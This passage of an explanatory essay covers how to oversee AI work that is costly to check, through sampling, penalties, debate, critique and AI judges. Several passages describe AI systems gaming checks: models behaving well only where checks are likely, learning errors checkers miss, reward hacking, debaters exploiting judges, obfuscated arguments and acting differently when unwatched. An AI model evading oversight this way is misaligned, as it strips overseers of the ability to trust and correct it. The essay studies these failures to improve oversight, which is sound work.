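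AI checkers need computing power as well. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to 2.1 to 3.9 times that of a run without a checker. The extra cost can still be worthwhile. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recommends giving AI checkers more computing power as AI systems produce more mathematics, because false intermediate results otherwise accumulate and ruin later work.

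A more serious objection from Catalini and colleagues is that an AI checker may share the producer's blind spots. If 10% of answers are wrong and the checker misses a fifth of those, 2% of all answers are undetected errors. If shared blind spots make it miss four fifths, 8% are, although the checks cost no more and the firm may believe it has verified everything. How often this happens is an empirical question, and their model assumes a large penalty for shared errors without measuring it.

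## Overseeing work that cannot be checked in full

A company that has 10,000 AI-written answers and time to check only 60 has alternatives to relying on a second AI system to check the rest. It can check a random sample, penalise false answers, make producers do more of the checking, refuse some kinds of work, or try the answers on a small scale first. Each method works only under certain conditions.

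### Checking a random sample

Suppose a share p of the answers is false and someone checks k of them at random. The chance that the checks miss every false answer is about

(1 − p)ᵏ.

If 5% of the answers are false, checking 59 at random will find at least one false answer about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Manufacturers use the same formula to judge products from a sample. According to Quality Digest, 59 samples without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the items meet the standard.

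If 5% of the answers in a large collection are wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the collection holds 10,000 answers or ten million. Sampling saves less on a single report. If 8 of its 150 claims are false, a reader has to check 46 to have the same chance of finding one. Experts needed 17 minutes per claim to check technical reports. At that rate, checking 46 claims takes 13 hours, compared with 42 for the whole report.

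A random sample measures average quality but doesn't identify the false answers outside it. Reviewers who checked a random 400 of Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed vulnerability findings, for example, could estimate the share that are real to within about five percentage points. They would still have to check the rest to find out which ones are real.

Sampling fails when a single error matters more than the average quality. If one of 10,000 items has a fatal flaw, checking 59 at random gives a 0.59% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 9,500.

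Low error rates are also hard to verify in self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. For low error rates, the number of error-free checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so showing that the cars are twice as safe as human drivers would take twice as many miles.

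Developers of language models test them on hundreds or thousands of requests, while users send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a request produces a harmful answer, even when that probability is low. They then use the ten riskiest requests in the test to forecast how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set will be. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

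This method assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests, and its forecasts can vary a lot with the test set. It also assumes that smaller risks can be used to predict larger ones. The planted codeword described earlier can't be predicted this way, because the rest of the code looks normal.

### Penalties for false answers

If the penalty is large enough, a small chance of detection can discourage people from submitting answers they know are false. Suppose a producer gains g when a false answer passes, loses L when the checker catches it, and gains nothing by not submitting it. If the checker catches a share q of false answers, submitting one earns (1 − q)g − qL on average. This is negative when

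q > g/(g + L).

With a gain of $100 and a loss of $5,000, the threshold is 100/5,100, or about 2%.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this threshold for a state considering whether to secretly break an arms control treaty. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may try to cheat. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers their use in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

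The chance of catching a false answer depends on what share of the answers the checker examines and how often the checker recognises a false one. In Huang and colleagues' hidden test, experts caught at most 87 of 120 false claims, or about 73%. At that rate, checkers would have to examine 2.7% of the answers to catch 2% of the false ones.

False accusations raise the threshold because they make honesty less worthwhile. If an honest producer has a 10% chance of losing $3,000 through a false accusation, the threshold in Avenhaus's model rises from 2% to (100 + 300)/5,100, or 7.8%.

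The threshold also rises if producers don't know which of their answers are false, as many of curl's reporters apparently didn't. Suppose half of a producer's answers are false, and the producer can find out which by spending $60 to check each one. Checking is worth the money only if the chance of detection exceeds about 4.3%, so a 2% chance isn't enough.

Checks also have to be unpredictable. In 1997 Munich's ticket inspectors collected fines worth only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. Inspectors also need to commit to checking. When everyone seems honest, checks look like a waste of money, but cheating becomes profitable again if the checks stop. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can solve this by credibly announcing in advance how strict the checks will be.

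In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a one-year suspension for authors if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output, such as an invented reference or a chatbot's leftover comment. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as saying that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper". An error that is easy to find thus serves as evidence of others that are harder to find. This evidence will be weaker if authors use software to remove invented references but leave the rest unchecked.

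If arXiv caught one offender in five, the rule would discourage anyone who would lose more than four times as much from a suspension as they would gain from the paper. But research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) warn that the rule may be impossible to enforce at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that tools for detecting such papers soon go out of date because AI changes and users adapt.

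The rule can also hurt careful authors, since arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible. In Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026), the economist James Miller objects that an author may be unable to check a citation in a language that only a co-author reads. Some suspended authors must get papers, typically three, through peer review before arXiv will accept their work again. Requiring incontrovertible evidence should keep false accusations rare, but it also increases the number of careless authors who go unpunished.

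Penalties don't work if the producer has nothing to lose. If L is zero, the threshold is 100%. A banned user can open a new account, and a company without money can't pay damages. Penalties can also fall on the wrong people. According to CERN Courier, people have submitted papers to arXiv that listed entire research collaborations as authors without telling them.

An AI system has no money or career to lose, so a fine has to fall on the company or person who uses or develops it. If the law or a contract makes them liable, they have a reason to check its work.

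During training, a low score can take the place of a fine. Suppose a false answer scores 100 points if it passes and loses 5,000 if a checker catches it, while "I don't know" scores zero. Once checkers catch more than 2% of false answers, these answers score worse on average than "I don't know", so training should discourage them. But at that rate, about 49 of every 50 false answers still earn points, so the model may need a lot of training to learn to avoid them. It may also learn to make errors that checkers overlook, or to be accurate only where checks are likely. A penalty after training has no effect on the model unless developers use it for retraining.

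### Making the producer do more of the work

In May 2026 GitHub tightened the rules of the programme that pays people for reporting flaws in its products. A report now needs a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. Reporters may use AI but must verify its findings before submitting them. GitHub closes reports in categories it has already listed as ineligible, which can lower the reporter's reputation score on HackerOne.

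A reporter who has made an attack work has already done much of the checking, and GitHub only has to repeat it. But some real flaws are hard to demonstrate. Microsoft's scanning system failed to produce a working demonstration for 34 of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, so a rule strictly requiring one would have excluded those reports. GitHub still has to reject some accurate reports. For example, if a user downloads malicious code and it runs, GitHub generally doesn't count that as a flaw, because it holds the user responsible for deciding to trust the code.

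In July GitHub (2026) added a minimum reputation score. People below it can submit up to four reports while they establish a record. If 15% of a newcomer's reports are valid, the rate among reports curl received in spring 2026, there is a 52% chance that none of the first four will be valid.

GitHub also cut its public payments and created an invitation-only programme that pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw, compared with $5,000 in the public one. One way to qualify is to find two high-severity flaws, so a newcomer earns $10,000 for work that would earn an established researcher $40,000. This limits what GitHub spends on unknown reporters, but gives talented newcomers less reason to start.

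Measures against bad reports can hurt even established researchers. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher, complains that organisations now take far longer to review valid reports. He doesn't expect to keep sending original research to programmes that treat him like someone with no track record. But a good reputation doesn't guarantee a valid report, since the false WebSocket report to curl came from a user with a decent one.

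A simpler method is to limit how much each person can submit. According to Gault (2026), submissions to arXiv had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two papers a month (澎湃新闻, 2026, citing an article in *Nature*). Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 new papers in October.

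A limit of two papers per author doesn't limit the total, because 21,000 people submitting two each can produce all 42,000. It also ignores quality, so an author with three careful papers has to hold one back, while an author with two worthless ones can submit both. Gooding (2026) describes a dispute over whether the limit should apply to everyone, but also notes that the flood of bad papers was already delaying good ones.

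Deposits are more sensitive to quality, because producers get the money back if their work is accepted. Suppose a valid vulnerability report earns $1,150, about the average that curl used to pay. Leaving aside the time spent writing reports, someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time loses money on average if the deposit exceeds 0.05 × 1,150/0.95, or about $61. For someone whose reports are valid 15% of the time, the threshold is about $203. A $100 deposit would discourage the first person but not the second.

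A deposit also works on anonymous submitters, because they have already paid. But it penalizes an honest beginner with a 5% success rate as much as a careless reporter with the same rate, and some people can't afford $100. It would put off people who report flaws without expecting payment, since they could only lose money. A checker who keeps the deposits gains by rejecting valid reports. Even a fair system takes work to run, which is one reason curl decided against fees.

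### Refusing work that is hard to check

A client can also refuse any answer that isn't easy to check. Whether this makes sense depends on how much damage wrong answers do and how much checking costs. Suppose 90% of answers are correct and each correct one is worth $100. The table shows the average gain or loss per answer.

| Policy | A false answer costs $500 | A false answer costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
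| Use every answer unchecked | +$40 | −$410 |
| Check each answer for $60 and use the correct ones | +$30 | +$30 |
| Check each answer for $200 and use the correct ones | −$110 | −$110 |
| Refuse every answer | $0 | $0 |

Refusing is best only if false answers are very damaging and a check costs more than $90, the average value of the correct answers. Even then, the client gives up nine correct answers for every false one it avoids.

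In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that hadn't passed peer review. Ma explains that AI had made papers without new research results quick and easy to write. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) cites an "unmanageable influx". The rule saves moderators from judging each survey, but leaves the checking to journals and conferences. Readers also wait longer for good surveys, and may never see those that can't get through peer review.

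Rejecting every answer whose reasoning nobody understands avoids the bad ones but also loses correct ones. An AI system might design a better battery, for example, without giving an explanation that engineers can follow. In that case, a company could build a few of the batteries and test them instead of rejecting the design.

### Starting on a small scale

A company can try an answer on a small scale without first establishing that the answer is correct, then watch the results and stop if something goes wrong. This works only if failures become visible while the harm is still small or reversible.

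Paul Christiano describes when this could work for AI in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about an AI system's average behaviour over a long time. Developers can then keep collecting data and retraining the system when it behaves badly. He aims for a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, of no more than some constant times

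ρ × k × √T.

Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions made before retraining can take a given decision into account, and T is the total number of decisions. If T grows 100-fold, the limit grows only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. Christiano's argument for this limit relies on mathematics that applies to learning problems simpler than training neural networks, though he expects networks to behave similarly.

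The limit offers little protection if ρ × k is large. A single decision that lets an AI system take control of resources or interfere with its own training could do irreversible harm before anyone retrains the system. Retraining also requires people to recognise bad decisions, and Christiano notes that feedback on some decisions may take years. He warns that even without a sudden disaster, a situation could get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

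One commenter now thinks that existing methods largely solve the low-stakes problem. That is more plausible for tasks where mistakes soon become obvious than for tasks where checking an answer takes more work than producing it. But developers who only need to know average behaviour can check a sample of decisions, even if each check takes a lot of work.

Some failures stay hidden even when the work is widely used. The memory error in curl's proxy code went unreported for three and a half years, although curl has billions of installations. Ordinary use rarely triggers a flaw like this, and an attacker who finds it has good reason not to report it.

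Wider use provides evidence about rare and severe errors much faster, but the public bears the risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that it may be impossible to measure the safety of self-driving cars accurately until a great many are on the road. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with 100 test cars. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* replies that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would drive that far in 14 years.

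That fleet would drive the 275 million miles in the earlier example in just over five months. But if the cars were as safe as human drivers, about three people would be expected to die in that time. If they were ten times as dangerous, the expected number would be 30, though the company would probably stop after the first few deaths.

### Matching the method to the cause

The best method depends on why checking is expensive.

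| Why checking is expensive | What can help |
|---|---|
| There are more answers than people can check | Limits on submissions, and random samples to measure average quality |
| The producer could supply a certificate but hasn't | Refusing answers that come without one |
| No practical certificate exists | Control over how the producer makes the answer, or refusal |
| The producer gains from false answers | Penalties if the producer has something to lose, deposits if not |
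| The truth takes years to come out | Small-scale use, if the harm is slow and reversible |
| One rare error could be disastrous | A full check or refusal, since samples will probably miss the error |

Many tasks are hard to check for more than one reason. The filter in Microsoft's pilot with GitHub cut the findings to a number the maintainers could handle, but it may have discarded real flaws. If it discarded about 1,900 findings, someone could check 59 of them at random. If all 59 were false alarms, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the discarded findings were real. But 5% would be 95 real flaws, so the filter could still have discarded nearly as many as the 99 reports it let through.

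## Whether AI assistance makes checking cheap again

Filters like the one in Microsoft's pilot with GitHub use AI to do checking that people have no time for. If AI could do this reliably, many tasks whose answers are harder to check than to produce would again take little effort to check.

Jan Leike (2023) makes the case for optimism in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI. Like Christiano, he argues that AI can search for bugs and people can then confirm them, which is usually quick once a model has identified the faulty line and an input that makes it fail.

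Leike extends this idea by sorting tasks into levels. Level one contains the tasks that people can check alone. Level two contains those they can check with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, such as pointing out bugs that people can confirm. An assistant trained on level-two tasks then helps people check level three, and so on. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to tell which level a task is on. A model might be better at telling this than its trainers, and behave well only on tasks it predicts they can check.

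Some of the earlier cases support him. Most of OSS-Scanner's reports to curl described real problems, and automatic fact-checkers cost much less than experts.

The opposite view is that AI also makes producing answers cheaper, often by more than it does checking them. Suppose AI triage cut the cost of checking one of Contrast Security's findings by 90%, from $36 to $3.60. Checking would still cost 40 times the 9 cents spent producing the finding, and a cheaper scanner would produce more findings. An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI producer. Its report that an answer contains no errors is a universal claim, which someone would also have to check.

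### Critique

In critique, a model lists faults in an answer and a person decides which are real. In 2022 OpenAI researchers found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques, and in 2024 the company's CriticGPT outperformed individual people at finding bugs in code. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that critic models can invent problems. They also cite the 2022 study's finding that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

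Leike recommends testing assistants by planting flaws in real answers and seeing whether people find more of them with the assistant's help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools, without human checkers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results don't show how much work a person would need to do to confirm those 93.

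Even a very productive critic can't establish that an answer has no flaws left. If it catches a share c of all flaws and has found n, the expected number remaining is about

n(1 − c)/c.

At Litvak's best rate of 71%, a critic that has found 20 flaws has probably missed about eight, and one that has found 40 has probably missed about 16. We should therefore expect more undiscovered flaws when the list of confirmed ones is long.

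The value of c also varies with the kind of flaw. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. For these errors c was zero, so a review with no criticisms would not have been evidence that the paper was complete.

Comparing two critics' lists can't reveal how many flaws there are of a kind neither can detect. Suppose one critic finds 40 flaws in a paper, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second critic found 60% of the first one's flaws. If it found 60% of all flaws, there are 50 in total, of which the two critics have found 46. But if neither can detect omissions, their lists would be the same however many omissions the paper had.

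*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. As with research reports, finding an omission means redoing much of the work. A survey about AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), also pointed to omissions. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed.

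### Interactive proofs

For some mathematical problems, a weak checker can establish a claim about every possible case by questioning a much stronger prover. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of 100 points are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ relabellings to rule out.

The checker can instead secretly pick one network by flipping a coin, shuffle its labels, and ask the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the copy gives no clue and the prover has to guess, so its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

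This is an interactive proof. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a fast checker can verify answers this way for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. The theorem assumes that the problem has an exact mathematical definition and that the checker can make random choices and follows the procedure. The result holds even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power, but an honest prover may need an enormous amount of it to convince the checker.

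Human judgement has no such definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the theorem no longer holds when a calculation can consult a "black box", such as a person's opinion. The standard proof turns every step of the calculation into algebra, which requires knowing how the step works. An audience member at Leike's talk had tried and failed to think of an equivalent for ordinary arguments.

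People also make mistakes when checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly. If someone misrecorded 10% of the answers in the network example, an honest prover would pass all 20 rounds only 12% of the time. The checker would have to allow some wrong answers and ask more questions to compensate.

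### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides which one is right. Competition between the systems makes up for some of what interactive proofs lose when they depend on human judgement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version is called doubly-efficient debate. One system writes out its whole argument, the other points to a single step that it claims is wrong, and the person judges only that step. If the argument is correct, there is no bad step to find. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the opponent can find it by going through them all. A person might therefore judge one step out of 10,000. The theorems make several assumptions:

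- A person with enough time could check the complete written argument, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- Human judgement of a single step counts as correct.
- In the versions that work for any such argument, the judge can question separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate.

Where people's judgements vary, the conclusion also must not be too sensitive to small changes in them. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures this sensitivity, but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol still require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though much smaller constants might work.

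Writing out every step can also be impractical. In recursive debate, one system splits its claim into parts, the opponent challenges one part, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left. If each round halves the argument, a million steps shrink to one in 20 rounds.

A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Suppose it claims that a number is prime when the number is the product of two huge primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test shows both systems that the number isn't prime, so they know one of these claims is false. But neither can tell which without factoring the number, and the honest opponent will probably challenge the wrong range. The planted codeword described earlier poses the same difficulty. Obfuscated arguments also arose in experiments that the researcher Beth Barnes described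 in 2020.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover still splits the claim into parts, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. In the prime example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't reliably gain from challenging these estimates.

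Their main theorem has different conditions for honest and dishonest provers. An honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. In a chain of steps where any error makes the conclusion wrong, ρ is as large as the number of steps, and the method loses its advantage over checking the full argument.

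The guarantee against a dishonest prover requires an estimator with more computing power than the prover, and the main factor in the bound grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The guarantee doesn't require stability. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Another theorem shows that the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly, but only if training reaches a suitable equilibrium of the game between the two systems.

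### People who check with AI help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested AI assistance on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI checker searched the web, collected quotations and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. People instead judged the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower.

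| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| As above, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The form of the help mattered. Search results and quotations helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed the AI too readily and did worse than unaided people on sentences the AI had misjudged. Showing them arguments for both verdicts, as in a short debate, made no clear difference.

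The division of work also saved a lot of time. At the speeds Jain and colleagues report, collecting five or six human ratings for every sentence would take about 420 hours, while collecting them for only the 280 uncertain sentences would take a little over 100. But about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors were in sentences where the AI was confident, so no person would have looked at them.

The benefit of assistance did not last. After more practice, single raters reached 82.7% accuracy without help. Search results and quotations then made no detectable difference on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate.

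*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested longer debates on little-known developments in science and technology. Across several experiments with 507 people, participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

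Debate therefore helped, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss, and the people who read debates had more room to improve. Giving more weight to some votes in a group raised accuracy to 65.3%. But in AI panels whose judges were all alike, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected themselves. The persuasion studies described earlier also suggest that true claims have no automatic advantage.

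### AI judges and stronger systems

Debate takes almost no human time when an AI model acts as the judge, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may have been due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their experiments, a stronger model answered programming or logic problems, a second copy of that model criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged it. Compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed, adding criticism improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge verified the criticisms. In the two pairs that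 didn't improve, the judge mostly treated the criticism as evidence in itself and checked less than before. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so the method need not take much computation.

Judges can also influence what debaters argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models preferred to defend positions that suited the judge's persona over positions they had initially favoured. When debaters took turns, whoever spoke second had an advantage. According to Carro and colleagues' review of recent work, using debate in training has reduced reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. In another experiment, however, debaters learned to exploit the judge.

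The success of checking also depends on how much stronger the system is than its checker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) rates both on a chess-style Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. It estimates how often trusted models could oversee a system 400 points stronger, using a series of intermediate models if necessary. Success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game, and they were lower for even stronger systems. These estimates come from games and a fitted model, so the order of the four tasks is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

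### When models share errors

Catalini and colleagues' worry that AI checkers share the producer's blind spots now has some measurements behind it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n equally correlated ones are worth is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

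where r is the correlation. For ten judges it gives about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even a million judges would be worth fewer than five.

Using different kinds of judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models designed to make decisions, and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge accepts wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly related ones. They underrated more accurate models, which is a problem for anyone who wants a weak model to supervise a strong one.

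A model that recognises an error may still make it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that, in one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when they had to solve the problem.

AI checkers can be useful even when they share errors. Litvak's systems together caught 22 more errors than the best one did alone, because the errors they missed only partly overlapped. But the number of checkers that agree is a poor measure of how much has been checked.

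### The generation-verification gap in models

Models often judge answers more accurately than they produce them, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds:

- A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it.
- A computational gap arises when a solution is harder to find than to check, as with a sudoku.
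- An aesthetic gap is the difference between writing something good and recognising that it is good.

Researchers studied factual checking by training small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could recall it, and later training on other subjects damaged recall more than recognition. When the researchers trained a model on a changed version of a fact, it gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model used as a fact-checker could therefore approve outdated claims.

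Like Pandit and colleagues' results on competition proofs, these findings concern accuracy, not how much work checking takes. Recognising a fact also depends on its having appeared in the training data, so a factual gap is little help in checking a new experimental result.

Chen and colleagues found that models did much worse when they had to list every correct answer than when they judged candidates individually. In one test, models saw a short list of words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, and either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fitted. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both omissions and wrong inclusions, the largest model in one family scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. The same models could write a program for the rule almost perfectly, and letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering closed its gap between judging and listing.

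Errors in model-written software tests proved harder to fix. Models added requirements that weren't in the specification, so their tests accepted only 19 to 42% of correct programs. Extra reasoning helped one frontier model but not another. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a known correct program reduced false rejections to 5% or less, but left only 5 to 39% of the sets. Developers increasingly use models to write the tests and answer keys that make checking easy, so a person still has to supply a correct example or check the tests.

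A checker that works well at first can also fail when a model is trained against it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories that were scored against a fixed list of criteria. The training score kept rising, but the stories did not consistently improve. Comparing stories in pairs and adding new criteria during training worked much better, and human judges preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

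### Delegating alignment research to AI

Leike wants to use AI for alignment research because people may not solve the hardest problems in time. He thinks such research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If it weren't, he argues, researchers with good ideas could not convince their colleagues, and everyone would have to come up with the same ideas independently.

That is a good argument that people can evaluate some alignment research, but it is weaker for AI-written research because human colleagues usually cooperate and produce far fewer papers. Leike also grants that AI trained on human approval would have an incentive to make proposals that look good but contain flaws people can't easily find.

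*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that delegation could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't directly measure whether a very advanced system is safe, so they must rely on indirect evidence. If AI agents make systematic mistakes in producing or combining this evidence, people could conclude that a dangerous system is safe. Human researchers make such mistakes too, but AI could produce many more studies with subtle connections between them. If the errors in 100 studies were as correlated as those of Hossain and colleagues' judges, the studies would provide less evidence than five independent ones.

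Delegation is easier to justify when a test can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that each tried to fix one known problem, such as deception or obeying requests designed to bypass safeguards. Benchmarks chosen in advance measured whether a fix worked, so people did not have to judge the agents' reasoning. However, a model can improve on a deception benchmark and still deceive people in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

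Research on debate is itself hard to check. An earlier version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error. This supports Leike's view that experts can recognise a flaw in alignment research once someone finds it, but the first version had already appeared with the error.

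AI can do much of the searching for flaws in alignment research, since people can confirm many of those it finds. Using AI to conclude that a system is safe is much riskier, because that is a universal claim. Prover-estimator debate could in theory help with such claims, but only if the AI can answer every subclaim and the argument still holds when one of them is wrong. A safety case that depends on a single untested assumption, such as that a model behaves the same when nobody is watching, would not meet the second condition.
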